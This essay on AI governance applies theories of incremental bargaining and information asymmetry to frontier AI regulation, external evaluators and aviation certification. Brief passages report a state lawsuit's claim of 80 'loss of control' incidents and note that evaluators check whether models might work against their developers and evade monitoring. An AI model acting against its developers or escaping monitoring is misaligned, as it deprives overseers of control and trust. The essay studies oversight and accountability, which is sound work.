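The fourth round begins after a year, when the agency has received 40 notices, most of them about trivial faults. It has also missed a serious incident because the developer decided it did not count as serious. An employee tells the campaign group, which tells the press. The agency then adds examples to its definition of "serious" and stops asking for notices of trivial faults.

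Nobody designed the two-stage rule or asked for it at the start. The agency supports it for the early warning, the developer for the legal protection and the campaign group for the yearly count. Without the campaign group, the deadline might well have stayed at 10 days, so the deadline is a product of the negotiation.

If attackers usually try a successful method on new targets within two days, a three-day deadline for the notice is too long, however many parties agreed to it. The agency also had no good way to tell whether the engineers needed the 30 days the developer asked for, because only the developer had the records.

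### What the theory needs

Lindblom thought this untidy process often beat central planning. In *Relevance as Well as Realism*, another section of the 1959 essay, he gave the example of income distribution in the United States. No part of government had an overall policy on it, but farm groups, unions, school boards and tax authorities together produced one. A problem that one body neglected became the main concern of another. He argued that almost every interest had its "watchdog", though not always a strong enough one. Because each change was small, groups could anticipate each other's next moves and repair the damage afterwards.

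In his 1961 paper, Lindblom follows a new highway programme through the same process. The President's advisers think about defence, congestion and economic growth, and ignore nearly everything else. The states and the toll-road authorities defend their interests when the plan reaches Congress. Years later, church leaders notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays, and look for ways to bring them back to church. They need not know that the highways were the cause. Lindblom counted this in the system's favour, because someone eventually defended a value that everyone had overlooked.

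The example works because the churches already had organisations, attendance could recover, and a delay of several years did no lasting harm. A biological attack made possible by an AI model would differ on every count. The people it would kill cannot organise, because they do not know who they are. This is an extreme case of a familiar problem. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties, and the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the most widely shared interests are the hardest to organise. Scharpf and Mohr add that people struggling to reach agreement are especially likely to ignore harm to outsiders. A developer and an agency could both benefit from a deal that left the public worse protected.

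Lindblom saw part of the difficulty. In his 1959 essay, he concedes that one agency might destroy a value before another could defend it, and replies that important values can be lost under any form of organisation. That is true, but it does not show that the loss is equally likely under all forms.

### Dror, Etzioni and the charge of inertia

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist and early critic of Lindblom, thought his theory justified inertia. In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Dror argued that small changes suffice only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. A safety standard that suited last year's models may be a poor starting point for this year's if the new models have new capabilities.

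The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a different complaint in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), that because partisans differ in power, the policy they arrive at will favour the strongest and hardly count those with no organisation. He also thought that small decisions mostly work out the consequences of a few large ones, such as going to war, and that incrementalism does not explain the large ones. He recommended looking over the whole field in little detail, then closely examining the parts that seem to need it. A regulator working this way might review all the main dangers of AI each year, then spend most of its effort on the two that had changed most.

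Lindblom's main reply to the charge of inertia, in 1979, was that small steps need not be slow, since a quick series of them can change more than a rare large reform. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* likewise holds that the size of a step implies nothing about the pace or direction of change. This answers the charge in principle, but in practice the steps have to come at least as fast as the problem changes, and a legislature that amends its AI law every three years is not taking quick steps.

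By 1979 Lindblom had also conceded that incrementalism and mutual adjustment might work best for secondary issues, while "grand issues" needed broad and even utopian thinking about possible futures. Scharpf and Mohr considered this too self-critical. *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015), a review by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, finds that Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning has held up well, and that the evidence for limits on individual reasoning and for the effects of conflicting preferences has grown stronger since 1959. It finds a more mixed record for incrementalism as a method for solving complex problems.

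Applied to AI, this verdict supports Lindblom's doubts that anyone could design a complete safety standard in advance, but it gives much less assurance that bargaining will produce a good one.

### The privileged position of business

Lindblom himself challenged the idea that mutual adjustment is a fair contest. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business holds a stronger position than other interest groups because governments depend on private firms for jobs and growth but cannot order them to invest. Governments therefore have to offer inducements. An official who expects a tax or a safety rule to drive investment away may drop it without being lobbied. Scharpf and Mohr call this deferential adjustment and note that business need not actively pursue it. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the argument to the government of Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, and its dealings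 with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory there.

Lindblom's argument changes what counts as evidence of influence. In the invented example, the agency relaxed its deadline from three days to 10 before negotiating with anyone. A researcher who compared the first published draft with the final rule would miss that concession, and might conclude that the developer lost ground, since the deadline fell from 10 days to three. Similarly, a demand that never appears in any draft of a real AI law may be one that nobody cared about, or one that officials thought the industry would not accept.

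This argument can explain too much, because an influence that leaves no trace is hard to disprove, and business does sometimes lose. The political scientist David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies repeatedly lost fights over environmental, consumer and safety laws from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, then recovered their influence. Their privilege seems to vary with the state of the economy and with how well their opponents organise. On this view, AI developers start with an advantage that grows when a government badly wants an AI industry, but they can still lose.

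### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Policymakers can correct errors in small steps only if the errors are reversible. *Assessing incrementalism*, which gives the theory only qualified support, identifies reversibility as one of the theory's assumptions. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, because anyone may have copied them. If the model later proves dangerous, a stricter rule will protect people only from future models.

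Feedback may also come too late, even where a mistake could in principle be undone. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011) recounts that Lindblom complained in his later work that societies respond late to pressing problems. He blamed the poor quality of public and private inquiry, not incrementalism.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse offered the best-developed reply in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies. They found that regulators had often avoided disaster without foreseeing everything. Regulators still worked by trial and error, but they guarded against the most serious errors by taking strict precautions at first and testing for the worst dangers before experience could reveal them. They then relaxed or tightened the rules as they learned.

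A developer could apply this by taking the irreversible step last. It might give a model to a few hundred vetted researchers, then to paying customers whose access it can withdraw, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This approach makes sense for frequent faults but is much less useful for rare ones, which a few hundred careful researchers will almost certainly miss. The developer may then take the lack of reports as reassurance.

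So a theory of small steps suits some parts of AI policy, namely reporting deadlines, paperwork and the frequency of routine tests, where a bad choice does some harm but the parties can revise it. It is poorly suited to setting the limit that should stop a release, because the parties might learn that the limit was too loose only through a catastrophe.

### What happened when agencies negotiated rules openly

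American agencies have tried formal bargaining over rules, and researchers have compared it with the usual procedure. Normally an agency drafts a rule, publishes it, receives comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first tries to reach consensus on the draft with a committee of affected parties, usually including companies and public-interest groups. Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits, reasoning that people seldom sue over a rule they helped write.

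Cary Coglianese tested both predictions in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly using rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, only slightly less than the roughly three years for its other rules. Opponents challenged six of its 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about 35 percent of significant rules under two major environmental laws. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. But agencies choose rules for negotiation partly because agreement looks possible, which should have favored the negotiated rules in these comparisons.

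In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, disputed Coglianese's findings. He objected to how Coglianese had measured the time and to his inclusion of rules on which the negotiators had not truly reached consensus. He also argued that counting lawsuits treats a narrow, quickly settled challenge like an attack on the whole rule. Coglianese stood by his conclusions in a 2001 reply. Harter's point about lawsuits seems fair, since a dispute over one technical detail is a much smaller failure than a court striking down a rule. But it doesn't give supporters clear evidence of the large savings they had promised.

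Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed people who had taken part in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those in the negotiated rulemakings reported learning more, rated the final rule more highly and were more satisfied with the process. This lends some support to Lindblom's view that parties discover what they want, and what others can accept, by dealing with each other.

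The participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that the rules protected people better. People who have spent months on an agreement have reason to think well of it, and those harmed by a bad rule may never have taken part in the negotiation. The research gives grounds to expect that negotiating AI standards will produce better-informed parties and more goodwill, but not to treat the parties' satisfaction as a measure of safety.

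### Giving a public-interest group a seat

If bargaining neglects people who have no defender, one remedy is to appoint a defender for them. Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and called it tripartism. The law would give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

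They reason that a company that complies willingly and an agency that overlooks honest mistakes both save money compared with constant inspections and lawsuits. But the company gains even more if it cheats while the agency stays lenient. A sensible agency prevents this by turning strict whenever it catches the company cheating. A captured agency, one that has come to serve the industry it regulates, stays lenient, so the company can go on cheating.

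A third party with the same information and legal powers as the agency can punish a company's cheating directly and expose the agency for letting it pass. A company that wanted leniency would then have to win over the third party as well as the agency, which makes capture harder and less attractive.

The company might capture the group too, or the group might be so hostile that it wrecks useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could take it from one that had been captured or had lost touch with the people it spoke for. This requires several capable groups. If only one or two groups in a field can interpret the results of a dangerous-capability test, there is little competition for the seat.

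Inviting civil society to take part, as the EU did when it drafted its Code of Practice, is a much weaker arrangement than granting it tripartite rights. In the invented example, the campaign group took part in the negotiation but learned of the missed incident only because an employee came forward. With tripartite rights, it could have inspected every notice the agency received, but it still would not have found the incident there because the developer had never reported it.

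## How private technical knowledge changes a bargain over safety

In the invented example, the agency missed a serious incident because only the developer knew about it. Frontier developers hold a lot of knowledge like this, and the other parties to a negotiation often cannot tell how much they hold or whether their account of it is true.

### What only the developer knows

Developers know what their unreleased models can do. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it learned of three models that had finished training between July and October but were not available to the public. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes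 that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. Anyone drafting a rule that autumn based on the models then on sale would have been using outdated information.

Developers also know their own test results and how much they trust them. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with the private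 estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

Internal incidents are even harder for outsiders to count. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure yet.

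A developer knows roughly how much a safeguard such as a filter slows the model, how many harmless requests it blocks and how many engineers work on it, and nobody else has the data.

Developers don't know everything that matters. The police know more than developers do about how many people are planning attacks. Anthropic shared a range of sensitive internal data with METR, but researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

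### A safeguard of unknown cost

Suppose a safeguard is worth 6 units to the public and costs the developer either 2 or 8, with equal chance. Only the developer knows which. The regulator can require the safeguard or leave it out, and wants to maximize the public benefit minus the developer's cost.

| Policy | Result if the cost is 2 | Result if the cost is 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never require it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
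| Always require it | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Require it only if the cost is 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The regulator would like to follow the last policy but cannot do it by asking developers their costs. A developer whose cost is 2 can escape the rule by claiming that it is 8, so every developer claims 8 and the regulator learns nothing. The best it can do is always require the safeguard, for an average of 1. An accurate check of the cost would raise the average to 2, so the regulator should pay up to 1 for it.

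Checks are sometimes wrong in practice. If a check is right with probability *q*, whatever the true cost, relying on it yields 3*q* − 1 on average, or 1.7 for a check that is right nine times in ten. If the check is right less than two-thirds of the time, relying on it is worse than always requiring the safeguard.

The regulator's ignorance hurts some developers. A developer whose cost really is 8 has to install a safeguard that costs more than it is worth, because nobody has reason to believe its complaint. It would gain by showing officials its accounts. But if officials came to think that the chance of a low cost was below one in three, they would not require the safeguard, because requiring it would do more harm than good on average. A low-cost developer would then escape a worthwhile rule. Developers can therefore benefit from shaping what officials believe about the industry, even if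 officials distrust each company's claims about itself.

A regulator that could charge 6 to any developer without the safeguard might not need the check. A developer with a cost of 2 would install the safeguard and one with a cost of 8 would pay the charge, which gives the same average of 2 (the charge only moves money from the developer to the public). This works only if the regulator knows that the safeguard is worth 6. With frontier AI, the developer often knows more about that too, because a safeguard's value depends on how dangerous the model is.

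### Why unverified statements lose information

In the example, a developer's statement conveys nothing, but a statement that nobody can check may still convey something. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much. One party knows a fact and sends a message about it, and sending the message does not itself affect that party's payoff. The other party then makes a decision that affects them both. The message can be more precise when their interests are closer.

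Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The agency wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the developer wants them 10 points looser. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rules and what it wants. If the agency believed any exact figure the developer reported, a developer whose model had a danger of 60 would report 50. The agency would expect this and add 10 to every report. The developer would then report an even lower number, and the agency could no longer learn anything from exact figures.

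A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the developer states only whether the danger is above or below 70, and the agency sets strictness at the average danger for each range, 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with safer models prefer 35, and those with more dangerous ones prefer 85. Every developer therefore tells the truth, but the agency learns only which range the danger falls in, even though the developer knows the precise figure.

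If the developer wanted rules only one point looser, its message could distinguish as many as seven grades of danger. If it wanted them 25 or more points looser, no message would carry any information. The vagueness also hurts the developer, because the agency will often set rules that are much too strict for the model. A developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its next model will be therefore has some reason to want a way to make its statements believable.

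The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should treat silence as bad news, and nearly every seller will then disclose. By that reasoning, an official should assume the worst about any test result that a developer withholds. The argument is weaker when there are innocent reasons for silence. Developers have some good ones, since detailed results may help competitors or attackers, and an official cannot easily tell whether a developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing finding.

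David Baron and Roger Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982) analyzes the problem from the regulator's side, assuming that a regulator can offer a firm a range of deals and learn about its costs from the one it chooses. Suppose an agency pays a developer to monitor its model for misuse. The first unit of monitoring is worth 7 to the public and the second is worth 5. The developer's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4 per unit. If the agency knew the cost, it would buy two units from either kind of developer.

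An agency that did not know the developer's costs would have to pay 8 to be sure of getting two units, leaving the public a net gain of 4. It could raise the public's average gain to 4.5 by offering a choice between one unit for 4 and two units for 6. A high-cost developer would take the first deal and break even. A low-cost developer would make a profit of 2 on either deal, so a tiny bonus would lead it to choose the second.

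Baron and Myerson's result has the same two features. The low-cost firm keeps a profit that a regulator who knew its costs would not have paid, and the high-cost firm does less than it should. In this example, the high-cost firm does one unit of monitoring, although a second was also worth its cost. AI regulators seldom pay for safeguards, but they can offer things companies value, such as legal protection or less paperwork. If regulators don't know a company's costs, they will tend to offer more than they need to and get less safety in return.

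### Why stronger rules can suit the companies they bind

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that developers always use their knowledge to argue for weaker rules. It models a game between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as health care or law. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The generalist then invests in the model's safety and performance, and the specialist adds to both. Either can decline to take part. They share the revenue, and each wants the largest share it can get after its own costs.

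A simplified version of the model that includes only safety reproduces the two main results. Suppose each unit of safety earns 20 in revenue, split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*².

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Specialist must bring the total to 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
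| Generalist must reach 10 and specialist 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

With no rule, the two companies reach a total of 10. A rule that requires the specialist to reach 8 lowers the total to 8, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The generalist now knows that the specialist has to reach 8 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and saves the money. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and find that it happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation. A rule on the generalist alone never has this effect.

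In the last row, both companies are better off under a rule twice as strict as their own practice. Each receives half the revenue from any safety it adds but pays the whole cost, so without a rule both invest less than would maximize even their joint profit. Neither would raise its investment alone, but a rule that binds both removes each company's worry that the other will take advantage.

A developer may therefore sincerely want a strict rule. But the generalist also prefers the weak rule in the middle row to no rule, because it moves the cost to someone else. An official can't tell from a large developer's support for regulation alone whether it wants a strict rule or a weak one. To recognise that 8 is a weak requirement, the official would have to know what the companies would do without it, which depends on their costs.

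The model leaves this difficulty out, because its players all know one another's costs and the regulator can see how safe the product is. The regulator sets the minimum without bargaining, and the companies might negotiate only how to split the revenue. The mutual benefit also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. Customers may well pay more for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack, whose victims may not be customers.

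### Information capture and public comments

Besides withholding knowledge, a developer may gain an advantage by handing over too much of it. The law professor Wendy Wagner described this kind of advantage in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider comments on a draft rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook an important one. A company with many experts therefore has reason to submit long, highly technical comments. Officials spend their time answering them, and groups that lack the staff to follow the argument drop out. Wagner calls this way of gaining control of a decision information capture.

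Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in American AI policy. They collected 40 federal dockets (draft rules or requests for information on which an agency had invited comments) and removed short submissions and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 substantial comments. They then used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited.

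Businesses were the largest group of commenters but supplied less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses most often cited websites.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results are evidence against the claim that companies overwhelm agencies with research. But the study held comment length constant, and Wagner's argument is largely about volume. A company could still overwhelm an agency with an 80-page comment that cited very little. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical content. A developer that describes its own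 unpublished tests supplies information that nobody else can, but it has nothing to cite.

The study's other finding, which may matter more, is that 38 commenters, about 5 percent of those examined, accounted for 55 percent of the cases in which an organisation cited its own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. If much of the evidence comes from a few organisations citing their own work, officials may see a narrower range of views than the number of comments suggests, whichever side those organisations are on.

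Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments had any influence, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. They cite research on 854 other federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Public comments also reveal very little about private meetings. Competitors can read the comments, so a developer with sensitive test results has good reason to describe them to officials in person. It can also use a meeting to demonstrate an unreleased model, suggest wording for a draft or hint that it may launch its products elsewhere. A company that cites little evidence in public may have none, or may have presented it privately. Researchers would need meeting records and successive drafts of the rule to tell which, and even these wouldn't show the concessions that officials make before anyone asks.

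### What senators heard

Hearings are public too, but witnesses can use them to influence general beliefs about AI, and in the safeguard example those beliefs determined whether the regulator acted. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing American values.

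Some claims lost their qualifications as people repeated them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also doubted that a pause in development would ever happen, although some experts had called for one.

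The evidence that industry was the source of these ideas is weaker. Leach pairs an NVIDIA executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke two hearings earlier. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about the technology's dangers. Senators may have held these beliefs already, or picked them up from the news. Leach sorted passages of testimony into themes, which can show that witnesses and senators spoke alike but not who persuaded whom.

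At the hearings, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She argued that such rules would reduce risks without hindering innovation. In the backfiring model, this means regulating the specialist and leaving the generalist alone, which lowers safety if the rules are weak. To judge the proposal properly, a senator would have needed to know how much safety IBM and its customers would each have paid for without the rules.

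### Testing by outsiders

One remedy is to let outsiders examine the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidate to the American and British government testing institutes and to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The company states in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported such testing since GPT-4 and that outside teams apply their own methods.

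Testers with this kind of access can measure a dangerous ability themselves instead of relying on the developer's word. They learn less about what happens inside the company. Pre-release tests do not cover models that the developer keeps for its own use, incidents during training, or whether employees follow the safety framework.

METR tried to fill some of these gaps in a pilot with several developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information METR could include in a public report.

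### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI made the same point about standards two months later.

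Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had to negotiate with evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Within days Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR.

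NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit, started at this level while reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, although Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

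OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed of the four. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
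| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
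| Publishing | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; a statement from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR may object in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |

Critics argued that OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find things the outsiders have overlooked. The restriction on interviews seems especially limiting, because the people most likely to know of an unreported incident may not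 be on the approved list. Other employees can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which may well deter them.

Access is also of limited use without enough time and staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

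### When the public sees the conclusion without the evidence

Redaction can limit how much of an outside check's evidence becomes public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This work began before the October agreement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than Anthropic now has over METR's embedded team.

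Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was studying. The argument is serious, but outsiders cannot assess it without seeing the evidence.

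The public must then rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, this is still an improvement, because a message carries more information when the sender's interests are closer to the listener's, and METR does not profit from selling models. It also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies provide the access and computing credits it needs for this work. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid conflict with the company, especially if the company can easily replace it.

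The right to disclose redactions lets readers learn that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it, although they cannot tell whether the missing evidence was reassuring. An agency with legal power to demand the original data could find out without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

The evaluators' announced assessments cover whether models might work against their developers, whether monitoring would detect it, and how well safeguards hold up, but not what the safeguards cost. When a developer tells a legislature that a requirement would be too expensive, officials still have little way to tell whether it would cost 8 or 2.

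## What happened in aviation, banking and genetic engineering, where the regulated knew most

Regulators depended on the knowledge of the people they regulated long before frontier AI existed. Aircraft makers understand their designs better than any government inspector, and banks know their borrowers better than bank supervisors do. In the early 1970s, few people understood genetic engineering except the biologists who had invented it.

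Aviation started with a fixed limit on catastrophic failures, so manufacturers and officials argued over how to prove that a design met it. Banking started with a fixed ratio of capital to risk, and the argument moved to how to measure the risk. Genetic engineering started with no rule, and the researchers wrote the first one themselves.

### A limit that no test can verify

American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is derived from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the target was fewer than one accident caused by these systems in 10 million flight-hours. Each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident is allowed a hundredth of that rate, on the assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 of them. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *Aircraft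 Software Certification* that less serious failures may happen more often. The limit includes a judgement about tolerable risk and a round-number guess at how many dangerous failure conditions there are, but it exists before any manufacturer applies for approval.

No test can show directly that a new system meets this standard. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours without failure. Engineers instead test components to a much lower standard and combine the results. If a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, the chance that two of them both fail is one in 100 million.

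This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both components, as a flock of birds might disable two engines. The pair then fails about once in a million, roughly a hundred times the calculated rate. Engineers cannot find every shared cause in advance, so Downer concludes that nobody should be able to predict such extreme reliability from tests and models.

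Yet most airliners have been about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer attributes this to regulators relying mainly on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, fly them for millions of hours and study every accident. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used both for decades. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in the 1950s, investigators found that square-cornered windows caused cracks, a problem that pressure tests had missed.

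Concorde broke with this tradition. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. Downer considers this an accident rate at least ten times that of conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it fits the argument that regulators know much less about a radically new design.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. Under its present scheme, some of them check parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

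The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had to classify each possible failure by severity, and it rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Usual practice allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing's own rating exempted this failure from the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures, so the company did not need to loosen that limit.

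The rating depended on how pilots would react. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it promptly. FAA guidance supported this assumption. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls, but did not reproduce the alarms that a faulty sensor would also trigger. On the accident flights, the pilots faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

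Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to share the result with the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about it did so.

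In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, noting that emphasising a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about that change approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

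Official inquiries disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. The House committee's staff called it excessive and described the FAA's failure as regulatory capture. They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also noted signs of such pressure. But it concluded that extensive delegation does not endanger safety if the regulator stays closely involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

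The Joint Authorities Technical Review's account seems more convincing on this point. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Delegating that much was normal, so it cannot by itself explain what went wrong, and the FAA's ignorance of one crucial system explains more.

The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which allows a manufacturer to reassess only the changed parts of an existing design and whatever those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this process handled separate changes well but their interactions poorly. Downer's argument implies that a familiar design is a good basis for prediction, but the MAX shows that familiarity can also draw attention away from a new function.

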